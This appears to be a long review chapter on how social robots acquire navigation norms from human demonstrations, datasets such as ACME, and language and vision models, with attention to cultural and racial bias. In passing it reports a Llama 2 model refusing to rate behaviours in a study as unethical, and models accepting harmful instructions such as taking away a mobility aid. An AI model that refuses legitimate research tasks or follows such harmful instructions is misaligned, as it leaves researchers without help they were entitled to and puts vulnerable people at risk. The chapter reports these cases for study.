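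Recordings of pedestrians show how people behave towards each other. They are plentiful, because one camera above a square can capture thousands of walkers who never touch a robot. But people who make room for another walker may not make room for a robot.

When a person drives the robot, the recordings show how people really react to a machine of its size and shape, but the robot's own conduct reflects the driver's idea of how a robot should behave. A cautious driver may stop for people far more often than a hurried one. A project also usually has far fewer drivers than there are pedestrians in a public square, so the robot learns from fewer people than it would from recordings of those pedestrians.

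### Two early collections

Much recent work uses two datasets from the early 2020s. One of them, *Socially Compliant Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (2022), provides 8.7 hours of people driving two robots of different builds, in 138 recordings covering 25 miles. The researchers trained a network to identify the driver, and concluded from the result that there is more than one socially compliant way to navigate. If the network recognised driving styles rather than something incidental, such as each driver's usual route, a robot trained on all the drivers may learn a blend that none of them used.

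The researchers also trained a robot to imitate the drivers and tested it with people in two situations. Participants found it safer and more socially compliant than a robot using move_base, a standard route planner with no social rules. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a thesis that presents the same dataset, uses this result to argue for learning from demonstrations. The trial shows that copying these drivers worked better than following no social rules, but it can't show whether copying other drivers would have worked better still.

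*Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (2023) introduced MuSoHu, a dataset of 285 walks, about 19 hours in total, recorded by people who carried the sensors as they walked. A robot can't copy everything a walker does. The researchers had to filter the jolts of human steps out of the speed data. Also, 45 of the labels mark narrow doorways where the walker opened the door or waited for someone else to open it, and a robot without an arm can copy only the waiting.

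As a first test, the researchers trained a network on ten of the walks and ran it on a car-like robot and a robot dog. Both robots avoided collisions, which is evidence about their safety but little evidence about whether they behaved politely.

Old demonstrations can stay in use through newer datasets. *MUSON* (2025), a dataset for training models to explain their navigation decisions, takes its scenes from MuSoHu, so it shows the same walks. It also leaves out the walker's long-term goal and earlier instructions and treats each frame as a separate decision. A model trained on single frames can't learn a norm that depends on what happened a moment earlier, such as thanking someone who has just stepped aside.

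### ACME's eight sites

The largest attempt so far to include several cultures appeared in July 2026. In *ACME*, Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined recordings by eight teams in five countries. The dataset has 29.35 hours of data from the robots and 43.5 hours of pedestrians' movements recorded by overhead cameras.

| Site | Robot | Robot data (hours) | Pedestrian paths |
|---|---|---|---|
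| National University of Singapore | Robot dog | 6.54 | 31,848 |
| Miraikan science museum, Japan | Suitcase | 7.53 | 21,322 |
| Keio University, Japan | Suitcase | 1.35 | 5,095 |
| Carnegie Mellon University, US | Suitcase | 1.56 | 1,987 |
| University of Michigan, US | Service robot | 3.20 | 3,728 |
| George Mason University, US | Wheeled rover | 3.45 | 3,186 |
| University of Extremadura, Spain | Service robot, 1.33 m tall | 3.29 | none |
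| University of Bonn, Germany | Robot dog | 2.43 | 4,892 |

Marpally and colleagues count seven robot embodiments in one place and five distinct robots in another. The seven include two versions of the suitcase, a wheeled robot that a person holds by the handle.

Seven of the eight sites are university campuses and the other is a museum, so the recordings mostly show students, staff and visitors. People in a hospital or on a shopping street in the same five countries might behave quite differently.

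Singapore and the museum supply 74 per cent of the pedestrian paths and Germany supplies 7 per cent, so a model that gives every path the same weight learns mainly from the first two. Spain has no overhead recordings, so everything the dataset shows about how pedestrians walk comes from four countries.

The robot recordings are more balanced between keeping left and keeping right. Marpally and colleagues report that people prefer to keep left in Singapore and Japan and right in the United States, Spain and Germany. About 53 per cent of the robot hours come from the keep-left countries and 47 per cent from the others. A network without information about the country could therefore blend the two conventions. Camera images may indicate the country, for example through the writing on a sign, and the network could then learn each convention separately. It could still apply the wrong one on a campus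 that was not in its training data.

### Speed, side and spacing

Marpally and colleagues used the overhead recordings to compare how pedestrians move. Their speed comparison included only people who averaged more than half a metre per second. People in Singapore and at the museum walked at similar speeds in open areas, wide corridors and narrow corridors. Speeds differed more between sites, and people walked faster in Bonn and Singapore than at the two Japanese sites.

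They conclude that culture and the general character of a location affect speed more than layout does. But they explain the differences mostly by the locations: all the Bonn recordings and many from Singapore were made outdoors, the Japanese sites were crowded, and museum visitors slow down to look at exhibits. Since Bonn is the only German site, we can't tell from these recordings whether people walked as they did because they were in Germany or because they were outdoors. Footage from a museum in Bonn and a street in Tokyo would help separate the effects of culture and location.

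A robot that copied the pace of the museum's visitors would probably be fine in another museum, but it might get in people's way on a Tokyo pavement, even though it had learned to walk in Japan.

Marpally and colleagues found every pair of moving people who came within 4 metres of each other, and recorded where each person was relative to the other when they were closest. In open areas in Germany and Michigan, people usually had the other person on their left, so they were passing on the right. People usually passed on the right in American corridors too. In Singapore and at the Japanese museum, people tended to pass on the left in open areas and wide corridors, but this tendency was much less clear in narrow corridors.

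The side on which people pass is better evidence of a cultural difference than their speed is. Exhibits can slow people down, but a museum setting seems unlikely to make them pass on the left, and in each country the passing side matches the driving side. Even so, a robot that always kept left in a narrow corridor in Singapore would often move differently from the people there. At the crowded sites, people also followed each other closely and formed lanes, and a robot may do better by joining a lane than by keeping to one side.

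The spacing measurements are the hardest to interpret. In open areas, people left similar distances in front of themselves everywhere, though slightly less in Germany and slightly more in the United States. In corridors, the distance in front was larger in the United States and Singapore, at close to 2.5 metres, and people everywhere let others come closer at their sides than in open areas. Marpally and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about culture from the side distances, because corridors with the same label can differ in width.

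The 4-metre limit also affects these averages. It excludes pairs who stayed 5 metres apart, so the recordings can't show how often people keep that much distance. If the analysis includes friends walking side by side, they lower the average side distance, though people wouldn't want a robot to come that close. The averages are useful for comparing places, but engineers shouldn't treat them as the distance people prefer, which participants in the 42-country survey reported directly.

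### Predictors trained on older data

Many robots plan a path by first predicting where people will go. Marpally and colleagues tested five such predictors, which they had trained on ETH and UCY, two standard collections with about 40 minutes of recordings between them. Each predictor received 3.2 seconds of a person's path and made 20 guesses about the next 4.8 seconds. Only the best guess counted. The table gives the distance between that guess and the person's final position, in metres:

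| Predictor | ETH and UCY | All of ACME | People walking in ACME |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialGAN (2018) | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| AgentFormer (2021) | 0.47 | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| SGNet (2022) | 0.48 | 0.74 | 1.39 |
| TUTR (2023) | 0.44 | 0.59 | 1.09 |
| MoFlow (2025) | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.06 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because ACME has many people standing still, who are easy to predict, while most people in the older collections are walking. On that comparison, the errors more than doubled. A robot that aims to pass a metre from someone could hit them if its prediction is a metre out. Its errors would also be larger than those in the table, because it cannot know which of the 20 guesses is best.

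Unfamiliar cultures may explain why the predictors failed, but the test data also included wandering museum visitors, denser crowds and indoor spaces, and Marpally and colleagues don't report the errors by country. A better test of culture's effect would train a predictor on one American campus, then compare its errors on another American campus with those in Singapore.

Two general-purpose models that steer robots from camera images, ViNT and NoMaD, also did worse on the new data. The last point of ViNT's predicted path was 0.46 metres from the demonstrator's on SCAND and 0.85 metres on ACME. This is as expected, since both models were trained partly on SCAND. Anyone who buys a robot that runs one of these models therefore also gets some of the habits of SCAND's drivers.

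All these scores use the demonstrator's behavior as the standard. If ViNT had left a group more room than the operator did, its error would have gone up. Marpally and colleagues also use an earlier measure of social compliance, which is how far a planner's route departs from the demonstrator's. A rude driver would get a perfect score on this measure, because the driver's route would be compared with itself.

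### How the operators set the norm

Many of the norms in ACME come from the instructions given to the operators. The teams looked for places with crowds, corners and narrow passages, at busy times. Each operator chose a destination before setting off and marked the beginning and end of the drive. The resulting trips are short and purposeful, whereas SCAND and MuSoHu consist largely of long wanderings. Such trips suit a delivery robot, but they give a robot that patrols a lobby or keeps somebody company no obvious demonstration to copy.

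Operators also marked drives to discard, for instance when a pedestrian came over to talk to them. Discarding these drives makes the data cleaner, but a model trained on it has fewer examples of how to behave when people are curious, such as when a child asks the operator what the robot is doing.

Four sites recorded robot speech. In Singapore and Extremadura, Spain, operators drove the robot from a distance so that passers-by would think it was autonomous. They could make it say "Excuse Me", "Please Give Way" or "Attention, Robot Here". They used the first two mostly when people blocked the robot or it was moving close to them, and the third mostly at blind corners and near people who were looking at their phones. The robot dog in Singapore, at most 40 cm tall, gave this warning in a wider range of crowds than the 1.33-metre robot in Spain, probably because people overlooked it.

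All three phrases are requests for people to notice the robot or move for it. "Excuse me" can also serve as an apology, but the robot has no phrase for thanking people or inviting them to go first. A model trained on this speech could learn when to ask people to make way, but it would not learn to say "after you", even if a good operator would often have wanted to say it.

At Keio and the museum, operators walked with the suitcase, holding it, and when they said "excuse me" in person they pressed a button to record it. These operators spoke much less than the remote operators did, although the two pairs of sites recorded similar amounts of driving (8.9 and 9.8 hours). Marpally and colleagues suggest that pedestrians responded to the person rather than the suitcase, and that remote operators spoke more because they had less control.

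This difference could easily be mistaken for a cultural one, because both sites with walking operators are in Japan and both sites with remote operators are elsewhere. A model that received the country as an input could learn that robots should say less in Japan, when the recordings may show only that a person holding a suitcase has less need to speak. If the museum then bought an unaccompanied robot that used this model, the robot might approach visitors without saying anything to alert them.

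The walking operators sometimes said "excuse me" because they were cutting between people who were interacting, which they considered a reasonable way to drive in a dense crowd. But the annotators of SocNav1 were told to give such a route a low score. A robot trained on the operators' driving would therefore learn to take routes that a robot trained on SocNav1 would learn to avoid.

### When pedestrians follow each other through

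Perhaps the operators were right, since people don't always go around either. In *Invisible walls*, Terwilliger, Di Silvestri and colleagues (2026) tested when people do, in four field experiments with 4,911 people at an American university. In the simplest, the researchers sent 99 students to look at a mural and blocked their way back with either two women facing each other or two chairs. Only 6 of the 51 students who met the women walked between them, while everyone who met the chairs did.

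On busy paths, the odds that a pedestrian would walk between two actors were about a third as high when the actors looked at each other instead of at their phones. The odds were about a seventeenth as high when the actors stood 5 feet apart instead of 10. Talking also lowered the odds, but made no further difference once the actors were looking at each other. A robot would need to notice where people are looking to imitate these pedestrians well, but an overhead recording of people's positions doesn't show that.

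But Terwilliger and colleagues found that pedestrians were more likely to walk through a conversation if others had done so in the previous five seconds, even after allowing for how crowded the path was and for the rush between classes. Lack of room therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. This fits Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm only as long as they think enough others do.

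A robot that learned from pedestrians by behaviour cloning would go around two people who are talking, but pass between them if the person ahead did. The speakers presumably mind the fifth intruder as much as the first, yet the training treats every pedestrian's path as correct. If people follow robots as they follow each other, which these experiments didn't test, a robot that passed between the speakers would lead more people to do the same.

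Terwilliger and colleagues also found that the odds of pedestrians walking through a conversation were about twice as high for conversations between women as for those between men. In another experiment, a single actor looked at a sign or a mural, and the actor's gender made no difference. The evidence is mixed, but pedestrians may apply the same norm more considerately to some people than to others, which would pose a harder problem for imitation than following the crowd does.

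### Four inches on a New York pavement

The best-known evidence concerns race and comes from "Seeing Racial Avoidance on New York City Streets", which Bryce Dietrich and Melissa Sands published in 2023. According to The Journalist's Resource, the researchers had two white men in their twenties stand talking near the middle of a Manhattan pavement for several 15-minute periods. Two Black men of similar age, height, weight and dress did the same. The experiment ran at two sites on two sunny days in 2017, and city traffic cameras recorded how 3,552 pedestrians went past.

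On average, pedestrians stayed 3.1 to 4.4 inches (about 8 to 11 cm) farther from the Black men. About 93 per cent of the pedestrians did not appear to be Black, but the researchers found no meaningful difference between their behaviour and that of the others. Sands said that a few inches may sound trivial but add up for somebody who experiences this on every outing.

Frese (2025), in *Report for the Nature Human Behaviour Mass Reproduction Initiative*, reran the analysis and got the same results, which held under many but not all alternative calculations. The sites were only in wealthy parts of one city. Because so few men stood on the pavement, some other difference between the pairs could also have contributed to the results, despite the matching.

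Legewie, Shiffer-Sebba and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "Seeing racial avoidance on New York City streets"*, tried a similar experiment in Berlin. Pedestrians kept about 15 cm farther from Muslim men of Middle Eastern descent in traditional robes than from white men in jeans and T-shirts. But the pattern reversed on some streets, and whether the overall result was statistically significant depended on how it was calculated. The men also differed in both clothing and ethnicity, so the experiment can't show which difference people reacted to.

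Suppose a company trains a delivery robot on street video in which people pass white men at 100 cm on average and Black men at 110 cm. Individual passes vary a lot, say with a standard deviation of 30 cm, so nobody who watched a few of them would see a pattern. A network sees thousands. With 1,000 passes of each kind, chance would typically shift the difference between the two averages by only

30 × √(2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.3 cm

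The 10 cm gap is more than seven times that, so a network that can tell the two groups of men apart reduces its error by predicting 100 cm for one group and 110 cm for the other. The robot then keeps 10 cm farther from Black men, although nobody at the company asked for this or wrote any code about race.

Whether a network can copy racial avoidance depends on its input. Positions from an overhead camera don't include skin colour, so a network given only positions would learn one blended distance for everybody, unless something else, such as the neighbourhood, correlates with race. Camera images do show skin colour, but some of the teams in ACME hid all or part of it. The teams in Bonn, Extremadura and the Japanese museum masked people's whole bodies, three other teams blurred only faces, and George Mason and Carnegie Mellon did neither. The universities' ethics boards set these rules to protect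 privacy, but the masks would also make it much harder for a network to copy racial avoidance.

The New York and Berlin experiments show that the pattern exists in the kind of behaviour that imitation copies, and the example above shows how a network could pick it up. Neither experiment involved a robot, so the idea that a robot would copy the pattern is an inference, not an observation. An engineer could test it by showing a trained network pairs of scenes that differ only in the skin colour of the people in them and measuring whether the planned path changes.

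### Detecting unfair habits after training

Hurtado and colleagues anticipated this risk in 2021. They argue that a robot which learns social behaviour by watching people can pick up discrimination along with it, and propose two stages to deal with this. In the learning stage, the robot imitates demonstrations but also has to respect constraints, such as staying safe or keeping to the right. The relearning stage continues after the robot has gone to work:

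1. The robot keeps a log of its encounters, including distances, collisions, broken rules and how confidently it recognised each person.
2. Software sorts the encounters into clusters, such as close passes and wide ones.
3. For each cluster k and each protected characteristic n, such as race or gender, it calculates how strongly the two are related, D(k,n).
4. If D(k,n) is above a threshold u(n), the robot's reward goes down, and it learns a new way of moving.

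For example, suppose 60 per cent of the robot's passes by Black pedestrians are wide, against 40 per cent of its passes by white pedestrians. If D is the difference between these shares and the threshold is 0.1, then D is 0.2 and the penalty applies. (The numbers and this choice of D are only an illustration.) The robot can remove the penalty by passing everyone farther away or by crowding everyone, because the method equalises the distances but doesn't determine what the distance should be.

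Hurtado and colleagues accept some differences in how robots treat people. They say a robot has good reason to slow down near older people, but none to treat people differently by race. They particularly criticize an earlier navigation model that never lets a robot use the nearer of two personal zones around a woman. A robot using that model to guide visitors through a shopping centre would stay farther from women and might lose contact with them more often. Women in the 42-country survey wanted slightly more space from strangers than men did, but that is a poor reason to exclude all women from close assistance, and the preference may not apply to robots.

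They also criticise the choice of test participants. One earlier project tested an assistive robot's route planning in a corridor using only male participants, citing research on gender differences in spatial problem solving. A robot trained without data on people who walk slowly or use mobility aids has a similar gap, and may mispredict where those people are going.

Hurtado and colleagues did not test the relearning framework on a robot, and the cleaning robot, guide and hospital courier they discuss are imagined cases. Calculating D also requires knowing the race or gender of the people the robot met. Hurtado and colleagues accept that this information is rarely available, and suggest raising an alarm whenever the encounters form clear clusters. But a robot that works in one wide corridor and one narrow one will produce clear clusters even if it doesn't discriminate. Telling whether clusters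 reflect discrimination would take either a human reviewer or software that guesses people's race from video, and many of those people would find such software worse than a robot keeping an extra 10 cm away from them.

A robot can also treat groups unequally without copying anyone. "Fair navigation planning" (Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) studies fairness in robots' path planning, including in emergencies. In an invented example, a rescue robot has enough battery to search one of two districts, with 90 people in one and 60 in the other. It finds the most people if it always goes to the larger district. If most residents of the smaller district are old, the robot never looks for them, even though nothing in its software refers to age. Choosing by coin toss gives everyone the same chance of being found, but the robot then finds 75 people on average instead of 90.

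This kind of planning determines whom a robot reaches, not how it behaves when it gets there. It also requires a definition of fairness, and the two options in the example would satisfy different definitions. Recordings of pedestrians can't provide that definition or show that four extra inches are acceptable, because they contain only what people did.

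## Whose norms do language and vision models bring to a robot?

People have also written a great deal about how others should behave, in etiquette guides, advice columns, novels and angry posts about neighbours. A large language model learns to predict text by training on huge amounts of such writing, so its output reflects many opinions about manners. An engineer can have a robot query a model like this before it acts, without collecting any ratings or recordings.

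The robot's software describes the scene in words, or sends a picture to a vision-language model. It adds a question, such as how appropriate vacuuming would be from 1 to 5, or which of several actions would be best. The engineer can use the model's most likely answer, or the probabilities it gives to all the possible answers. If p(k) is the probability of the score k, the expected score is

ŝ = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

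If a model gives the scores 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, for example, the expected score is 3.35. These probabilities measure how likely the model is to produce each number, not what share of people would give each score.

Several groups of people influence the norms a model brings to a robot. Much of the training text comes from the internet, so people who write a lot online have more influence than people who don't. Companies then train the model further on people's judgments of its answers, which adds those people's preferences. Finally, the robot's engineer writes the prompt, and describing the vacuum as "noisy", for example, already steers the model toward an answer.

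### A first guess and a correction

GRACE, the system by Doğan and colleagues that uses annotators' written reasons, starts from a language model's guess and corrects it:

1. A classifier predicts whether people would agree about the scene.
2. Software turns the scene's features into a written description, and a language model gives each of nine actions an expected score.
3. If the classifier predicts agreement, the robot uses the language model's scores unchanged.
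4. If it predicts disagreement, the robot also uses a person's reason. Software reduces this to seven numbers, one for each theme. For distance, the number is 1 if the person says the robot is far away, 0 if they say it is too close and 0.5 if they don't mention it.
5. A second network takes the nine scores and seven numbers, compresses them into 32 numbers, and uses those to produce nine corrected scores.

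The second network can also be used in reverse to suggest reasons for a person's scores. In one scene, people gave a score of 1 to vacuuming and mopping, and a 5 to starting a conversation. The reasons the network rated most likely were that the robot was close to people and the room was crowded.

Tests on MannersDB+ compared the scores with people's ratings:

| Method | Error (RMSE) | Correlation |
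|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's first guess | 1.37 | 0.34 |
| Network trained on scene features, with no language model | 1.21 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o's guess, corrected without reasons | 1.21 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o's guess, corrected with reasons | 1.09 | 0.57 |

The last two rows leave out annotations without a usable reason. On all the data, the corrected scores had an error of 1.10 and a correlation of 0.52. More than half of the improvement over GPT-4o's initial scores seems to come from training on people's ratings, since correction without reasons lowers the error to 1.21.

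Once the network had the reasons, it hardly mattered which language model made the first guess. The smallest Llama model's guesses were much worse than GPT-4o's, with an error of 1.59 and a correlation of 0.15, but correction lowered the error to 1.09 and raised the correlation to 0.55. The corrected scores therefore mostly reflect the norms of the dataset's annotators and of the person who gives the reason.

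In step 3, however, the robot uses the language model's norms unaltered. A classifier decides whether a household gets the corrected scores or GPT-4o's, but it is only slightly better than chance on MannersDB+, so the outcome is partly luck. Even in the scenes where annotators agreed most, GPT-4o's guesses had an error of 1.28.

### Agreement with people about robots

Researchers can also ask a model the questions that people answered in a study about robots. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, did this with three studies of 186, 126 and 239 participants. The models are now old, but their mistakes are informative.

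In the first study, participants watched 16 videos, many of which showed a robot in difficulty. In one, it drove between two people who were talking and made them step back. Participants rated possible next actions for the robot, such as apologising, explaining itself, asking for help or carrying on without comment. GPT-4 received written descriptions of the videos, and its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with people's, where 1 means that both put the situations in the same order. The second study asked how desirable, intentional and surprising various behaviours were, and the figure was 0.83.

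GPT-4's scores were often too high overall, which a rank correlation doesn't show. On a five-point scale, it rated having the robot describe what was happening, or what it would do next, an average of 1.8 points higher than people did. Suppose people rate such commentary at 2.2 and GPT-4 rates it at 4. A robot that speaks whenever GPT-4's score is above 3 would keep talking when people would mostly prefer it to be quiet.

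The third study found that people sometimes judge a robot differently from a person who does the same thing, but GPT-4 tended to give both the same score. The difference between GPT-4's robot and human scores correlated with the difference in people's scores at 0.64 for how intentional the behaviour seemed, 0.20 for how desirable it was and 0.03 for how surprising it was. A robot that relied on GPT-4 would therefore have followed roughly the manners people expect of each other, even though nobody had decided that it should.

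The first two results also depended on a person describing the scene. When GPT-4's vision version received frames and transcripts from the 16 videos, it described only half of them correctly, and its average correlation with people fell to 0.57. It missed that the robot had forced people out of its way, which is the sort of mistake it would need to catch. Newer models may still have this weakness. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) compared five models with people on 30 written stories and 30 picture stories, and the models reasoned better about norms in the written ones.

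The training that companies add after the first stage also affected the answers, but models with and without it both gave some that a robot could do little with. A version of GPT-3 without this training gave the same score in every situation in the first study. The smaller of two Llama 2 models had the training and refused to rate eight of the behaviours in the second study, on the grounds that judging them was unethical.

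### Choosing what to do next

Robots see the world from their own position, so first-person video is a more realistic test than a written story. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions about clips filmed by people wearing cameras. Each clip stops before the wearer acts, and the model chooses among four actions and "none of the above". It must also choose the right justification. In one clip, a hiking companion is stuck in mud. The wearer could step in to help, stay back and offer encouragement, take another route, or go to dry ground and let the companion hold on to them. Rezaei and colleagues count the last answer as correct.

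The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both parts right 53.9 per cent of the time. People scored 92.4 per cent, and always choosing the same option would have scored about 25 per cent. On 200 questions that five annotators had checked and agreed on, the best model scored 64.7 per cent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better.

A model drafted the answers, two people checked each question, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They also rejected 58 per cent of the original samples. The remaining questions are therefore ones on which people were likely to agree, so the human score of 92 per cent doesn't mean that people agree about manners that often.

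Rezaei and colleagues report that all their annotators were from the United States, although the clips show people from a range of cultures. If the custom where a clip was filmed differs from the American one, a model that answers according to the local custom will lose a mark. A higher score therefore partly reflects closer agreement with American opinion.

GPT-4o also answered 11 questions based on footage from a robot, and chose both the right action and the right justification on one of them. It got both right on five when the five most relevant EgoNormia examples were added to its prompt, compared with eight for people. Eleven questions are too few to establish much, and the added examples reflect the judgments of American annotators.

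*SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that reuses robot footage from SCAND, the recordings of people driving robots. Models received each scene with the pedestrians numbered and a view from above added, and answered questions about where people were going and how they and the robot were affecting each other. Several people answered the same questions, and the best model matched their answers less often than a simple set of hand-written rules did.

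### When nobody mentions the rule

Multiple-choice questions make it obvious that manners are at issue. A person who asks a robot to fetch a cup usually won't tell it not to push in front of anyone on the way. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the instruction doesn't mention the norm. They built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 kinds of task, such as crossing a road, waiting in a queue or avoiding a private room. In every scene, the robot could reach its goal with or without breaking a norm.

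GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each planned the robot's actions from a first-person picture. They reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. When the prompt included the exact rule, they followed the norm in 63.8 per cent of trials. For private rooms, compliance rose from 0.7 to 71.3 per cent.

The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help:

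| Information added to the prompt | Goal reached | Norm followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| A broad category, such as traffic rules | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant objects and positions | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% |

The description mentioned no rule, but it worked almost as well as stating one. Gemini had apparently learned many of these norms in training but did not recognise that they applied. Rezaei and colleagues similarly attributed over 70 per cent of errors in EgoNormia to reasoning about norms and less than 25 per cent to perception.

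However, a person wrote each description, and choosing which facts to include is already a judgment about norms. Someone who didn't care about queues might not have mentioned that the people were in one. A robot can't count on having a person to describe each scene. When Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to write the descriptions from the picture instead, Gemini followed the norm in 50.2 per cent of scenes.

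Zhao and colleagues also chose the norms, which they say aren't universal. Without a hint, the planners never followed the norm of washing a used dish. Leaving a dirty dish in a shared office kitchen is rude, but in some homes a robot that cleared up unasked would be a nuisance. A low score can mean that the model missed a norm or that it followed a different one. The scores alone can't show which, although even when given the exact rule, the planners complied in only 42.7 per cent of the dish-washing trials.

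### Which countries the models match best

No test of this kind has yet compared how well models guide a robot in many countries, so the evidence comes from pictures and text. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,272 pairs of pictures covering 16 countries. The pictures in each pair differ only in a detail that matters locally. For instance, a guest in Japan gives a plate with four fish on it or one with three. The plate with four is offensive because the Japanese word for four sounds like the word for death. The model has to label each picture as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral, and scores only if it labels both pictures in a pair correctly. Annotators from each country checked the labels.

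The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 25.3 per cent of pairs right, compared with about 11 per cent for random guessing. Models did worst on countries in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and South-East Asia, and better on western Europe, Argentina and Brazil. They were also worse at recognising offensive behaviour than meaningful behaviour, although recognising offensive behaviour matters more for a robot that is trying not to offend anyone. *VideoNorms* (2025) similarly found that models understood American norms better than Chinese norms in video clips.

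Poor vision explains part of the result. When Yerukola and colleagues replaced the pictures with written descriptions, GPT-5.2's score rose from 22.7 to 45.3 per cent. It still got more than half the pairs wrong, so the models also seem to lack knowledge of local norms.

Extra training can change which countries' norms a model matches. Yerukola and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-VL 4B on 64,000 generated pictures with explanations, and its score rose from 14.9 to 27.7 per cent. The gains were largest in South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, at 15 to 25 points, but the score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points. A robot company that updates its model could therefore make the robot follow local norms better in one country and worse in another.

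The models do better on some countries than on others in NormViz, even though every question names the country. The results can't show whether naming it helps, because there are no questions without it to compare with.

Text-only studies address this question more directly. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT models with questions from international surveys of values. By default, the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling GPT-4 and its immediate successors to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's in 71 to 81 per cent of cases.

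A model's answers can also move towards a country's average because the model relies on stereotypes. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, found that asking a model for a country's perspective shifted its answers in that direction but sometimes produced stereotypes.

Models judge etiquette more accurately when they are given the relevant norm than when they are given the country. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) tested models on short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The models scored below 60 per cent when given the country and a general value, while the best reached about 82 per cent when given the specific norm. People scored over 95 per cent. But to give a model the norm, an engineer must already know most of what the model was supposed to provide.

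These findings may not carry over to robots. Questions about gifts and values hardly test whether a model can give the right distance for a machine passing somebody in a corridor. Even a model that gave every country's average distance correctly would be wrong about many individuals. Someone must also decide which country to name. A hotel robot in Zagreb could use Croatia for everyone, or guess each guest's nationality from their face or accent. If it guesses, a Croatian guest who looks foreign gets different treatment because of a stereotype.

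### The same task with a different person

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt et al., 2024) examines how language models' outputs for robots change with the identity of the person involved. The tasks included choosing a distance or facial expression, rescuing people and helping in the home. The models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied". In separate safety tests, models accepted harmful instructions, such as to take away somebody's mobility aid.

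In an earlier study, some of the same researchers tested an existing robot system that used a vision-language model. The system identified pictures of Black people as "human" less often than pictures of people of other races. The 2024 tests covered what the models wrote, not how robots behaved among real people, and newer models may respond differently. But if a model calls a man untrustworthy, a robot that acts on its outputs might keep its distance from him or refuse to hand him a parcel.

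The paired test for racial avoidance also works with prompts. A company can change a single word, such as the person's religion, and compare the distances the model recommends. Removing such words would prevent some discrimination, but a picture would still show skin colour and clothing. Removing them could also do harm, because a robot that doesn't know someone uses a wheelchair may leave too little room for it to turn. A robot that does know may avoid the person altogether. The paired test detects any difference in treatment, but a person has to decide whether the difference is considerate or insulting.

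### Who wrote the rules?

A company can also give the model a written list of rules, sometimes called a constitution, and tell it to reject any action that breaks one. This lets outsiders read at least some of the robot's norms and object to them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) compares many such lists. It credits some to Sermanet, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and others to Sermanet and Gemini, Google's model. It credits none to the people the robots would work among.

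The researchers generated rules from pictures of real places and from hospital reports of injuries, then had a model amend the rules to allow for exceptions. The best generated constitution matched their benchmark's answers 84.3 per cent of the time, a higher rate than with human-written constitutions or with none. This is encouraging for safety, but injury reports are a poor source of manners, because rude behaviour, such as driving between two people who are talking, seldom injures anyone.

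Having a model write the rules also makes it harder to tell whose norms they reflect. Gemini was trained on the same kinds of text and feedback as other language models, so a rule it wrote may contain the assumptions that a constitution could have corrected. A company could instead ask hospital patients or wheelchair users to write or veto rules, but it would have to decide whom to ask.

Even when everyone accepts a rule, a robot's behavior still depends on its model. In NormAct, planners that were given the exact rule still broke it in more than a third of trials. Many norms of movement are also hard to put into words, as Leibo and colleagues pointed out about conversational distance. A constitution might forbid a robot to crowd people, but unless it gives a distance, the model has to decide what counts as crowding. It would then rely on what it learned in training, which may suit a lobby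 in Chicago better than one in Nairobi.

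## Can a robot learn local and personal norms after it arrives?

Engineers who use ratings, recordings or language models fix much of a robot's behaviour before it meets the people it will work among. They can also leave some norms open until the robot arrives. The operator can then choose a setting, or the robot can start from knowledge of someone's culture, watch how people react, or ask them. Each approach lets someone at the site influence the robot's behaviour, though often not the person it is about to pass.

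### A setting chosen by the operator

*SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a route planner with four settings that an operator can change without retraining it. The settings, which each range from −1 to 1, control how much distance the robot keeps, which side it passes on, how readily it yields and how strongly it avoids splitting groups.

The planner is a diffusion model, which starts with a random path and turns it into a sensible one by removing noise a little at a time. At each step the network estimates the noise from the scene alone, and again for each setting in use. In the version the researchers tested, the combined estimate is

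ε̂ = ε(scene) + Σ wᵢ · [ε(scene, settingᵢ) − ε(scene)]

The term in square brackets is the difference that one setting makes, and the weight wᵢ amplifies it. The weights always add up to 5, so a setting used alone gets a weight of 5, while four settings used together get 1.25 each.

The network learned from paths that another program generated using penalties partly based on Hall's distances. The robot tries to avoid a zone around a person with a radius of about 0.5 metres at −1, 1.2 metres at 0 and 3.7 metres at 1.

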